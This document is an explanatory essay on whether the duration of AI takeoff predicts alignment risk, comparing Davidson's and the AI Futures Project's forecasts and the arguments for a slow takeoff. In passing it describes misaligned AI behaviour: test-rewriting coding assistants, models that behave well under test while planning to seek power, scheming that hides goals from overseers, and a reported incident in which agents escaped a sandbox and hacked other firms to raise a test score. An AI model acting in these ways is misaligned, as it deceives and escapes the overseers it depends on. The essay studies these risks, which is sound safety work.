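# Takeoff duration as a proxy for alignment risk

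## What does takeoff duration measure?

AI alignment is the field that tries to build AI systems that reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. A system that pursues other goals is misaligned. Some misalignment is only a nuisance. For example, a coding assistant asked to fix a program may instead rewrite its tests so that the faulty program passes. The more serious concern is systems much more capable than people, which could act on unintended goals in ways nobody could undo. Alignment risk is the probability that misaligned AI causes an irreversible loss of human control. It differs from alignment difficulty, which is the amount and kind of work people must do before very capable systems reliably pursue intended goals. The risk can be low even if alignment is difficult, or high even if it is easy, because it also depends on whether people do this work in time.

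Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from partly automating skilled cognitive work to matching or far exceeding humans at nearly all of it. Its duration is the calendar time between two capability milestones, so the figure means little unless those milestones are stated.

Several groups have built takeoff models, which project AI capability or automation over time. Their inputs include how much computing power ("compute") developers will buy, how much money and labour go into research, how fast algorithms improve, and how much AI speeds up the research itself. Each model produces a curve, and takeoff duration is the number of years between two points that the reader chooses on it.

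Readers and forecasters commonly reason that if only a few years separate the milestones, people will have little time to find and correct misalignment, so the risk of losing control is high. By the same reasoning, a long takeoff is reassuring because researchers could spend the extra years on precursor systems, the less capable AIs that are available before the dangerous ones.

Takeoff models estimate how long takeoff will last, but not the risk that follows from that duration. Tom Davidson, who built one of the best-known models, writes in his report for the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy that his framework can predict when AI could readily add $10 trillion a year to world output, or automate 30% of research and development. It cannot predict when AI becomes superhuman at deception, or when it would kill everyone if nobody had aligned it. Davidson adds that such events are plausibly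 correlated with things the framework does predict. Inferring risk from duration depends on that correlation, which his model does not estimate. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a newer model from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has the same gap. Its main output is a trajectory of AI's ability to automate and speed up AI software research. A forecaster who reads eighteen months off such a curve and predicts a 75% chance of catastrophe needs further assumptions to get that probability.

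### Where the clock starts and stops

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives the classic definition of takeoff as the period from human-level AI to superintelligence. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, calls these terms "very slippery" and notes that forecasters who expect AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any cognitive job as well as a person) within a year or two often have a mild version of it in mind. Because they start counting from a less capable system, their takeoff from AGI to radical superintelligence looks long, even if they expect the same technology on the same dates as a forecaster who reports a short takeoff.

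Davidson expected superintelligence to follow AGI in under a year, unless humanity chose to go slower. He reasoned that AGI could multiply the effort going into AI software research more than tenfold, and that the efficiency of AI algorithms was already doubling about once a year. But he spent most of his report on an earlier period, from AI that could do a fifth of cognitive tasks to AI that could do them all, because he thought the more important disagreement was about that period. His median estimate for its length was three years. The same forecast therefore put takeoff at under a year by Bostrom's milestones and at three years by Davidson's own.

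Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, defined takeoff speed in terms of economic growth. His 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, several times the rate of recent decades, and a one-year doubling means 100%. The test classifies a takeoff as slow or not, without giving its duration or measuring AI capability. Davidson considered a related measure, the time it takes annual output growth to rise from 5% to 30%. Economists can easily measure this, but he thought AI capabilities might increase very rapidly while bottlenecks elsewhere kept output almost flat.

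Cotra prefers to measure takeoff by physical technology. The measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year if, say, AI could do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers in 2028. On the view Cotra labels fast takeoff, AI improves itself into something vastly superhuman within months. Physical technology hardly changes during that time, then makes centuries of progress in months, weeks or even days. A takeoff measured by factories and laboratories would therefore begin only when one measured by AI was nearly over. On the slow view, AI improving AI also requires automating the physical supply chain, so the process is more gradual, and physical signs appear before scientists are fully automated. Even then the world becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most people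 who doubt AI could cause an existential catastrophe expect no takeoff at all.

Davidson distinguishes capabilities takeoff, the growth in what AI can do, from impact takeoff, the growth in what it changes. If developers align AGI, he weakly expects impact takeoff to be slower. He estimates that AI would take roughly three years to go from being able to do 20% of tasks to 100%, but that actual deployment would take about ten years to go from 20% to more than 95% of tasks, because firms adopt new technology slowly, threatened workers resist it and people are wary of handing over decisions. If developers fail to align AGI, he expects impact takeoff to be the faster of the two, because misaligned systems that collectively realised they could disempower humanity would no longer wait for anyone to deploy them. The duration of impact takeoff is therefore an awkward measure of alignment risk, because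 it depends partly on whether alignment has already failed.

The AI Futures Project measures takeoff from a milestone inside the AI companies. This is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. Next comes the superhuman AI researcher, which makes human AI researchers obsolete, and then Top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last is superintelligence, which exceeds the best humans by twice the margin by which they exceed the median professional. The project warns that its model translates skill at AI research into general ability only very roughly, so the date of Top-expert-dominating AI is less certain than that of the Automated Coder.

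None of these milestones marks when time to correct misalignment runs out. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists half a dozen things people may mean when they talk about the time remaining. They include the arrival of an AI with particular capabilities, a visible takeover, and the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Alignment risk depends on the point of no return, and neither Davidson's model nor the AI Futures Project's computes its date.

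AI could easily become capable of taking over before the final milestone, when it can do all human cognitive work. Davidson believed that AI at that milestone could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it tried. He also expected AI to be able to perform more than 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85%, before it had that power, so it could gain the power before reaching 100%. A three-year takeoff by his measure may therefore include a final period in which misaligned AI could already take over, in which case less than three years would be available to fix misalignment.

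### Davidson's two clocks

Davidson's calculation divides a distance by a speed. He measures the distance in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by a factor for the quality of the algorithms. If one operation with 2025 software does the work of ten with 2020 software, it counts as ten. He asked how much more effective compute developers need to train AI that can perform all cognitive tasks than to train AI that can perform 20% of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. His best guess was 10,000 times as much, or four orders of magnitude, and he found anything from one to eight orders plausible. The speed is the rate at which effective compute grows in the largest training run:

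effective compute = software quality × compute per dollar × dollars spent

Since the three factors multiply, their growth rates add. With human effort alone, the combined rate averaged about half an order of magnitude a year, so crossing a gap of four orders takes eight years. A fuller simulation with more bottlenecks raised the estimate to twelve years. It fell to five when Davidson let partly capable AI help with research and raise output along the way. He then ran the model many times with inputs drawn from the ranges he thought plausible, and the median was about three years. Part of that last drop comes from runs in which AGI needs little compute, because the gap below it cannot then be large. The rest comes from runs in which AI research is much easier to automate than other work.

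In the 2023 blog post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson gave his own probabilities, conditional on AGI arriving by 2100. He warned that they were still in flux and not robust. Each column below covers the period from AI that could readily automate 20% of the tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from the switch and could complete it within a year if they made it a priority.

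| Takeoff shorter than | Tasks in the whole economy | Tasks in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | about 25% | about 10% |
| 3 years | about 50% | about 30% |
| 10 years | about 80% | about 70% |

A takeoff shorter than a year is two and a half times as likely in the economy column as in the research column, though both describe the same expected future. They differ because Davidson expects AI to automate AI research before it automates the economy at large. When AI can do 20% of the economy's tasks, his somewhat aggressive guess is that it can do 40% of the tasks in AI research, which would speed research up by a factor of about 1.8. His conservative guess is 20%, for a factor of about 1.3. Takeoff measured by the economy therefore tends to start later, when AI is already speeding up progress, and leaves out slower years that the research measure includes.

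Suppose AI can automate 20% of AI research in January 2030, 20% of the economy in July 2032, all of AI research in January 2035 and the whole economy in July 2035. Measured from 20% to full automation, takeoff lasts five years for AI research and three for the economy. These durations match Davidson's median guesses. Someone who treats short takeoffs as dangerous will find the three-year figure more alarming, even though safety researchers work with the same systems on the same dates under either measure.

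Davidson called his choice of 20% "fairly arbitrary". He thought 5% was too low, since one isolated success such as automated driving could trigger it, and 50% too high, since by then AI might already be transforming the world. Nothing in his model favours 20% over 15% or 30%. Raising the starting point shortens the measured takeoff in every simulated future, and lowering it lengthens the takeoff, without changing the futures themselves. He knew of no very principled way to choose the end point either. An observer would also find it hard to tell when takeoff had started because, as Davidson concedes, the share of tasks AI can perform is hard to measure in practice and the economy keeps adding new tasks.

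According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson's original settings put AGI at 2040, but compute and algorithms have both advanced faster than he assumed. With newer data, his model gives median dates for AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project's model has three stages. In the first, AI automates coding, and the stage ends with the Automated Coder. In the second, AI catches up with the best humans in research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, and becomes a superhuman AI researcher. The length of this stage depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's taste is when coding is automated, and how quickly that taste improves from there.

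In the last stage, AI improves itself without human help. Ideas get harder to find as the field advances, but the AI also gets better at finding them. If its research taste improves fast enough, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before, and superintelligence can follow within months. If it doesn't, progress slows and further gains have to wait for more compute.

In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, gave a 30% chance of getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 60% chance in under three years. The model had produced 26% and 43% with his inputs. He raised both figures mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy. Top-expert-dominating AI comes before superintelligence, so his odds imply at least a 30% chance of reaching it within a year of the Automated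 Coder.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) changed the forecasting model so that a company must train a new AI model before it benefits from a better algorithm. Earlier versions let the company benefit at once, so the change reduces the chance of very fast takeoffs. The update also clarifies that the forecasts are conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. A society frightened of misalignment might choose to take longer, which the forecast duration doesn't account for.

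Brendan Halstead then adjusted the takeoff by hand. To account for the automation of hardware research, which the model leaves out, he capped each simulated run from the Automated Coder to Top-expert-dominating AI at a length picked at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. To account for unforeseen delays, he gave each run a 25% chance of a six-month minimum. Both adjustments are sensible guesses, but they make the shortest and longest takeoffs in his forecast, which are the ones that worry or reassure people, depend a good deal on his judgment.

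Three months later the project revised its dates sharply. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and had guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The forecasters converted these figures into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even in their most aggressive August distribution, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher sometime in 2027, and put the chance of Top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

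Those dates imply an upper bound on duration. No superhuman AI researcher existed when the forecasters published on 10 November 2026. If Top-expert-dominating AI arrives before 2028, and the superhuman researcher comes first, as in the model, then less than fourteen months will separate the two. Anyone who gives that arrival date a probability of 35% to 65% must therefore give a gap that short at least the same probability. The same forecasters wrote that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. That may be right, but it is a judgment about alignment difficulty and the companies, not a result from the model.

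The step from superhuman AI researcher to Top-expert-dominating AI is also where critics push back. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, notes that METR's evidence covers only AI research. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence usually argue that AI will need data from other fields, which companies may be slow to collect, and METR's finding gives them no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but doesn't claim to have settled the question. He also doubts that AI caused most of the speed-up, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments, which would itself speed up their work. Mowshowitz is closer to the forecasters, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

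*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) modifies the AI Futures Project's model by splitting research taste into two skills. The first is making gains from small experiments carry over to large ones. The second is making sure that the measured gains correspond to something of real value, which is harder to check and therefore harder to train. If both skills improve at the rate the AI Futures Project assumes for taste, Top-expert-dominating AI, which marks the end of the takeoff, arrives in June 2027. If the second skill improves at a sixth of that rate, it arrives twenty months later, in February 2029.

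If Tadepalli's bottleneck exists, going from Automated Coder to superhuman AI researcher could take months, and going from there to Top-expert-dominating AI could take years. Two forecasters who agree on this timeline could then report different takeoff speeds, one fast and one slow, only because they chose different endpoints.

### Arrival date and continuity

Much of the 2026 argument about AI timelines concerns when a milestone will arrive, not how long takeoff will last. At the start of the year, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved it to mid 2028. By August his median was November 2027, while Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Any of these dates is compatible with any view about the years that follow. In August, the expected dates moved slightly earlier, while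 the allowance for retraining made the forecast takeoff somewhat slower.

Forecasters still disagree widely about dates. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Kokotajlo gives a probability of more than 50% to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while the researcher Ege Erdil gives it around 20%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but that date alone doesn't tell us how long the takeoff would last, since a takeoff ending in 2040 could have begun one year earlier or ten.

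In Davidson's model, takeoff tends to be shorter when AGI arrives earlier. If AGI is easy to develop, it comes sooner, and takeoff has a smaller gap to cross. Developers would also still be using a small share of the world's chips for their largest training run when takeoff began, so they could cross much of the gap by using more chips. Davidson's median estimate was that training AGI would take 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms. Had it been 10^31, he would have put the chance of a takeoff under one year at about 40% instead of 25%, and under three years at about 70% instead of 50%. This correlation makes it harder to attribute risk to speed. If AGI comes early, fewer years of safety research precede takeoff, and an observer could easily mistake the effect of that shortfall for an effect of speed.

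Takeoff duration is also distinct from continuity. Progress is continuous if capability climbs without sudden jumps, and it can still be fast, though people often assume it must be slow. Davidson's model has no jumps, yet he put about 15% probability on a continuous takeoff lasting less than a year and about 60% on one lasting less than five years.

Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains. If AI capable of all tasks only had to be three times larger than AI capable of 20% of them, training it would take about ten times the compute. Davidson thought effective compute would probably grow more than fivefold a year during takeoff, and could grow a hundredfold. At a hundredfold a year, AI would cross a tenfold gap in six months without a sudden jump. Davidson's central estimate of the gap, 10,000-fold, would take two years to cross at that rate and nearly six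 at fivefold growth.

Sudden jumps in AI progress would shorten some takeoffs further. One in ten of the takeoffs in Davidson's simulations lasted less than 0.8 years. In his personal forecast he lowered that figure to 0.3 years, adjusting by eye for the model's limitations, chiefly that it leaves out delays in training and deploying AI and some kinds of discontinuous progress. But a takeoff that includes a jump can still be long. AI might go from 30% to 70% of tasks when somebody finds a better way to train it, then take eight years to reach the rest because some kinds of work are hard to automate. The takeoff would be long overall, but safety researchers would have had no systems between 30% and 70% to study.

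## Why would a longer takeoff make misalignment less dangerous?

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson writes that takeoff speed is correlated with factors that matter for strategy. In a faster takeoff, he says, people have less time to respond to clear evidence of danger before the point of no return, and fewer of them are paying attention. Researchers have less time to work on precursor systems. AI progress also has less time to spread around the world, so one company or country is more likely to gain an overwhelming lead. In his slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, he adds that with fewer early warnings, fewer laboratories and governments would get involved, and there would be less consensus among them and worse coordination.

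In the report, Davidson qualifies each of these claims with "all things equal". He gives less guarded practical advice in his 2023 blog post, where he writes that humanity "definitely should" choose to go slower between AGI and superintelligence.

By July 2026 the same reasoning supported a detailed policy proposal, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China agree to slow AI research and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Kokotajlo, one of its authors, argued in Axios' *First look* that delay "gives society more time to prepare and more time to solve the various problems". His co-author Thomas Larsen wanted to spread the development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Kokotajlo was more cautious in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He thought alignment was probably solvable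 with enough time, but that a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only humans did the research. He put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopted the plan.

The same month, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that companies, governments and society "may need the option to buy time" to address emerging risks and strengthen oversight. Since competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. They did not call for a slowdown to begin. Fortune (2026) described their language as careful and slightly vague. Some signatories went further in personal comments,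 including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote that going slower would give "much-needed time to make it go well".

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, assessed the letter in August and counted more than 1,300 signatures. It found that the letter offered no specific justification for its claims. Empirical evidence supported the claim that companies are close to automating AI research, but the claims that automation would be dangerous and that pacing is a good remedy rested more on qualitative arguments. The signatures are good evidence that many people inside the companies want more time, but they are not evidence of how much safety the extra time would add.

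In an essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests that the remaining disagreement about AI risk is mostly about takeoff speed, since even sceptics now often expect AGI within ten years. People who worry little expect a very slow takeoff or none, while those who worry a lot expect a six-month lead in AI to become a lead of centuries in weapons technology, and misaligned AI to be able to build whatever it needs to survive without us.

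This may well describe who disagrees with whom. But in Cotra's examples, speed is dangerous mainly because AI gains so much power over everything around it, rather than because researchers have too little time to fix misalignment. Someone could accept all of them and still think an extra five years would do nothing for alignment.

### From duration to risk

The inference from a long takeoff to a low alignment risk has several steps:

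longer takeoff → more usable time → more problems found → more problems fixed → lower alignment risk

| Link | What has to be true | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Longer takeoff → more usable time | The extra months come while there are useful systems to study and people can still act, and somebody spends them on safety | Partly arithmetic, partly a prediction about behaviour that needs evidence |
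| More usable time → more problems found | The faults show up in the systems and tests that researchers have | Causal, needs evidence |
| More problems found → more problems fixed | Researchers can remove the cause as well as the symptom, and developers wait for them to do it | Causal, needs evidence |
| More problems fixed → lower alignment risk | The repaired faults could have led to loss of control, and the extra months add less danger than the repairs remove | Causal, needs evidence |

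A takeoff model provides at most the calendar part of the first row. The last row matters even if research goes well. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents a model in which a developer that slows down reaches each capability level with more safety knowledge but spends more months exposed to that level's dangers. Delay helps only if the added knowledge reduces risk more than the added exposure increases it.

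A slow takeoff allows developers to refine their safety measures repeatedly before AI becomes much more powerful, according to the AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. In 2025 Anthropic published a plan that relies on repeated testing and repair. Under the plan, researchers audit a model at several points in its training. If they see signs of misalignment, they quickly look for the cause, rewind the training as far as necessary and try again. If they keep failing in the same way, they change plans and try to explain why alignment doesn't seem tractable.

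A longer takeoff allows more rounds of auditing, but a round is useful only if the audit catches the fault. Repeated failures are useful too, since the company would learn from them that alignment is hard. This lowers the risk only if the company then stops or changes its approach.

Kokotajlo thinks a takeoff of a few months would allow too few rounds of testing. Developers might have to halt several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes restart training with a different design. The methods that make a system safe might also require longer training runs. He also expects some failures to stay hidden until it is too late, and more rounds won't necessarily expose them.

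A longer takeoff could lower the risk in at least five ways. Researchers could study precursor systems, visible failures could alarm people, more research could be done in total, institutions could have time to react, and each generation of AI could help align the next. These mechanisms depend on different assumptions, so a forecaster can accept one and reject another.

### Precursor systems to study

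In a 2014 post for the Global Priorities Project, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord made an early case for preferring a slow takeoff. They defined takeoff roughly as the time from near-human AI to AI that far exceeds people in almost every area. A fast takeoff might take days, weeks or months, and a slow one years or decades. They thought that because nobody yet knew what form advanced AI would take, safety researchers might solve problems that never arose. A slow takeoff would give researchers a period in which they understood the threat much better and could direct their work accordingly, which could make the work "several times more valuable".

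Safety researchers may already have some of this benefit. In 2014 they had to imagine the systems they were worried about, but now they can experiment on large language models. If superintelligence grows out of these models, a longer takeoff from here would help researchers choose useful work less than Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected. If it comes from a different kind of system, researchers still have much of the difficulty they had in 2014 in foreseeing which work will be useful, and a long takeoff spent on language models might not change that.

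Davidson values precursors because they will be more similar in structure and behaviour to the dangerous systems. This helps only if they also share the faults that matter. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), experts expect most current alignment techniques to work only over a limited range of capabilities. One of these techniques is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The paper adds that there can be no decisive evidence about how hard alignment is until sufficiently capable systems exist.

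The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a related point in a footnote to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). An AI that behaves well in tests while planning to seek power after release must understand itself, people, and the difference between a test and the real world. A simple precursor can't have this fault, so studying one for years won't reveal it.

The useful period for studying this kind of problem therefore begins when a precursor is sophisticated enough to have it and ends when AI is powerful enough to do irreversible damage. If a two-year takeoff contained a full year of this period and a six-year takeoff contained only three months, researchers would have more time to study the problem in the faster takeoff.

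### Failures that people notice

Carlsmith calls early, visible failures "warning shots." All else being equal, he would like them to come sooner, because people can control them more easily and then have more time to work out what they mean. If highly capable AI follows soon after the first serious failure, researchers and policymakers have less time to respond.

One example came on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the incident led OpenAI to pause its model training. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, a leading advocate of fast development, later said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society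 could harden itself against new capabilities. The incident worked as a warning shot, at least at first. It was also easy to interpret because the agents had broken into another company's computers, whereas an AI that quietly gave slightly bad advice on safety research would not make headlines.

In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* (2022), AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued that takeoff speed determines who will do most of the alignment research. In a fast takeoff, the danger of AI taking over never looks much more obvious than it did in 2022, so most of the research falls to the people who were already worried. In a slow takeoff, many aspects of the alignment problem first appear as faults in systems that cannot cause a catastrophe, and companies assign many people to work on them. Shlegeris argued that the people who were worried from the start should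 then try to work on the parts of the problem they expect companies to neglect.

Shlegeris had changed his mind about some well-known alignment proposals for this reason. In one, people use their current AI to help judge the answers of the next one. In another, AIs argue against each other so that a human judge can more easily see which is right. He had once thought only alignment specialists would come up with these ideas. He now expected ordinary developers to use simple versions anyway because they were so obvious, though perhaps without developing them fully.

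His argument is a good reason to expect more alignment research in a slow takeoff, but companies will mostly fix faults that they notice and that cost them money. A developer will work hard to stop a coding assistant from deleting customers' files, but it has little commercial reason to investigate a model that pleases its customers while pursuing some other goal. A company might also train a model to stop showing a fault without removing its cause. Then a long takeoff with many early problems could end with systems that only appear well behaved.

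In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse write that human evaluators have until now been able to spot signs of misalignment and penalise them. But a model that schemes, hiding its real goals from the people overseeing it, could make many copies of itself and compromise other systems before anyone found out. For time to help here, a failure has to be serious enough to alarm people but still recoverable.

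### More research in total

Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected worry about AI to spread through society during a slow takeoff, until support for safety work matched or exceeded support for work on climate change. The total amount of safety work might then be "perhaps hundreds of times" what people had done before. Some research has to happen in sequence because each result builds on the last, and adding people does little to speed that up. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought the amount of extra work would probably outweigh this limit, and that a slower takeoff would also leave more time for sequential work.

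Neither figure comes from data. But if research becomes three times as valuable and there is 300 times as much of it, the combined gain is 900-fold, or nearly three orders of magnitude. How much this reduces alignment risk depends on how hard alignment is. If alignment takes somewhat more work than a fast takeoff allows, the gain is easily enough. If the work required could lie anywhere across nine orders of magnitude, with each order equally likely, the gain adds at most about 33 percentage points to the probability of success. And if alignment depends on one insight that extra people would not reach any sooner, the benefit may be close to zero.

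A reply under their post takes a similar view, recommending a broad range of guesses about difficulty because no argument on the subject seemed very robust yet.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that people who can influence how AI develops should generally push for a slow takeoff, because much more safety work would get done. They also concluded that people doing safety research today should generally prepare for a fast takeoff, because less work would get done in that case and each extra contribution would count for more. Suppose researchers would do 1,000 person-years of work in a fast takeoff and 200,000 in a slow one. An extra ten person-years today would add 1% to the total in the fast case, but only 0.005% in the slow case. The two recommendations are consistent as long as researchers don't plan the whole strategy as if a fast takeoff were certain, since the strategy may affect how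 likely a fast takeoff is.

One of their examples shows how preferring a slow takeoff can conflict with making alignment easier. They thought that AI modelled on the brain would be much harder to understand and control than AI with a clearer design. For the same reason, it might be worse at improving itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. A slow takeoff seemed so much better to them that they suggested we should perhaps prefer the brain-like approach. That approach would gain time by making alignment harder, so it could raise or lower the risk, but a forecaster who looked only at duration would count it as a clear improvement.

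The total also includes research done before takeoff begins. Davidson notes that if the compute needed to train AGI is held fixed, a faster takeoff means that AGI arrives later, because earlier systems do less to speed up AI development. In that case, researchers have more time before a short takeoff than before a long one. Their work in those years is less useful if they are still guessing what the dangerous systems will look like, but it has some value, and takeoff duration doesn't include it.

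The effect of time is also hard to separate from the effect of effort. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, gives takeover risks ranging from 7% in a world with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work to 75% in one with almost no dedicated effort. These are his judgments, and the two worlds differ in political will as well as time, so crediting the whole difference to duration would overstate the effect of time. Ten years in which companies treated safety as an afterthought might reduce risk less than two years of the cooperation he describes.

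### Time for institutions to react

Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart set out a more general version of the worry in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (2024). They compare it to stopping a car, where even perfect brakes don't help if the driver has no time to react.

The argument starts from the premise that AI may cause very rapid changes in technology and society. People need time to notice problems, understand them and choose a response, so faster change reduces their control over what happens. Eventually, change could become so fast that people have almost no say in it. If people aren't continually helping to choose their future, it will probably be bad for them.

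None of these steps involves misalignment. The argument would also apply if every AI obeyed its owner but the combined result changed too quickly for anyone to steer. It therefore supports worrying about speed in general more directly than it supports an estimate of alignment risk.

The paper also distinguishes several kinds of speed. AI could act faster than the people it replaces, companies could develop new AI systems unusually fast, AI could produce other technologies such as weapons faster, or society could change faster. A longer takeoff slows the development of new AI systems, but not necessarily the systems themselves. For example, an AI that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person will do so whether its developers spent two years or twenty building it.

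Grace, Young and Hart list several objections. AI may not accelerate progress much more than other technologies have, and it may help people detect dangers sooner as well as making the dangers arrive sooner. Civilisation's survival may depend less on deliberate steering than people think. The objection about detection is especially important for takeoff duration, because an institution's reaction time isn't fixed. A regulator that takes two years to study a new model today might take two weeks with good AI assistance.

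*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes two conditions. In the first, important changes in AI capability reach deployment more often than people can assess and respond to them. In the second, capability grows faster than control. The first can occur without the second because existing safeguards may already cover the new behaviour, the changes may be small, or companies may hold back deployment until they are ready.

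Suppose we could measure capability and control in the same units, and capability rises by 20 points during takeoff. If capability rises by 10 points a year and control by 6, takeoff lasts two years and the gap widens by 8 points. If capability slows to 5 points a year and control stays at 6, takeoff lasts four years and the gap shrinks by 4 points. But control research may depend on studying new models and using them as assistants. If control therefore slows by half too, to 3 points a year, the gap widens by 8 points over the four years, as much as in the two-year takeoff.

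IFP warns that if automated research at AI companies improves models much faster than it improves monitoring and control methods, the models become more likely to cause serious harm. It also warns that automating research could directly reduce human oversight. If a company hands its research to AIs and stops checking their work, a slower pace won't by itself restore the checks.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord also expected a slow takeoff to help institutions by giving competitors time to catch up. Several groups would then probably have advanced AI, and something closer to the existing balance of power would survive, leaving the world less exposed to a single system that turned against its developers. They thought it unclear whether such a world would be better overall. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* similarly concludes that a slow takeoff seems likelier to go well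 on the whole but isn't unambiguously safer, partly because AI may have changed the world so much before the greatest dangers arrive that planning for them is hard.

### AI that helps align its successors

The remaining reason to want a longer takeoff is that developers could use each generation of AI to help align the next. In *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI*, Holden Karnofsky discusses the danger that they won't get this chance. If AI quickly becomes much more powerful than its supervisors, people will face a harder alignment problem before they have aligned, roughly human-level systems to help. He thought this was plausible, but had seen no reason to put its probability above 50%.

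Kokotajlo's hopes for a ten-year delay depend heavily on AI doing the research. He imagines a billion AI researchers, as good as human ones and thinking a hundred times as fast, and finds it plausible that they could solve alignment in a few years. At that speed, each would do 25 years of thinking in three months. If they are honest and competent, a short takeoff could contain far more alignment research than a long one in which humans do most of the work.

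This is safe only if the first AIs people rely on are already aligned well enough to do the job honestly. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a plan for a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months over its competitors. The plan's turning point comes when AI roughly triples the labour going into AI research. From about then on, AI is very useful for safety work but also capable enough for scheming to be a serious concern, so the company has good reason to distrust the systems whose help it most needs.

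Under the roadmap, the company keeps improving its AIs until they could take over both AI research and safety research. It then pauses and spends most of its lead on making these AIs trustworthy before handing the work to them. The roadmap still describes a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the most likely outcome, because a company in that position has so little time.

More AI labour cannot fully replace calendar time while people still have to check the results. If AIs produced a century's worth of alignment research in a month, people would still have only that month to decide whether to trust it. The roadmap predicts that human understanding will become the bottleneck, because the company would have to hold smarter AIs back until people understood the AIs' work well enough to know it was correct.

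## How can takeoff duration be converted into a probability of catastrophe?

People who argue for a longer takeoff give reasons why it would reduce risk, but little basis for estimating by how much. To estimate the probability of catastrophe from a takeoff's duration, a forecaster also needs to know how dangerous it is to use AI of a given capability, how dangerous it is to develop the next, stronger system, and how quickly safety research reduces both dangers. In 2026 Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a takeoff model that includes all three.

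### Adding up the danger

The basic quantity is hazard, the chance per month that catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose the hazard is 1% a month for a year. Adding up the twelve months gives a cumulative hazard, H, of 0.12. The probability of catastrophe is slightly lower than 12%, because the later months are dangerous only if the world has survived the earlier ones. The exact conversion is

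P = 1 − e^(−H)

where P is the probability of catastrophe and e is about 2.718. As Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out, an H of 0.12 gives a probability of about 11%.

H and P are close when H is small and move apart as it grows, because H has no upper limit while P never reaches 100%. A 75% chance of catastrophe leaves a one-in-four chance of survival, so H is ln 4, or about 1.39. Halving H lowers P to 50%, and halving H again lowers P to 29%. If P starts at 25%, halving H lowers it by only about 12 percentage points. A safety measure that cuts the hazard by the same fraction everywhere therefore lowers P by a different number of percentage points for an optimist than for a pessimist.

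If the hazard stayed at 1% a month, an eighteen-month takeoff would have a 16% chance of catastrophe and a three-year takeoff a 30% chance. The longer takeoff is safer only if its average hazard is less than half that of the shorter one. People who find long takeoffs reassuring implicitly assume that safety work lowers the hazard by more than half.

### State and step hazard

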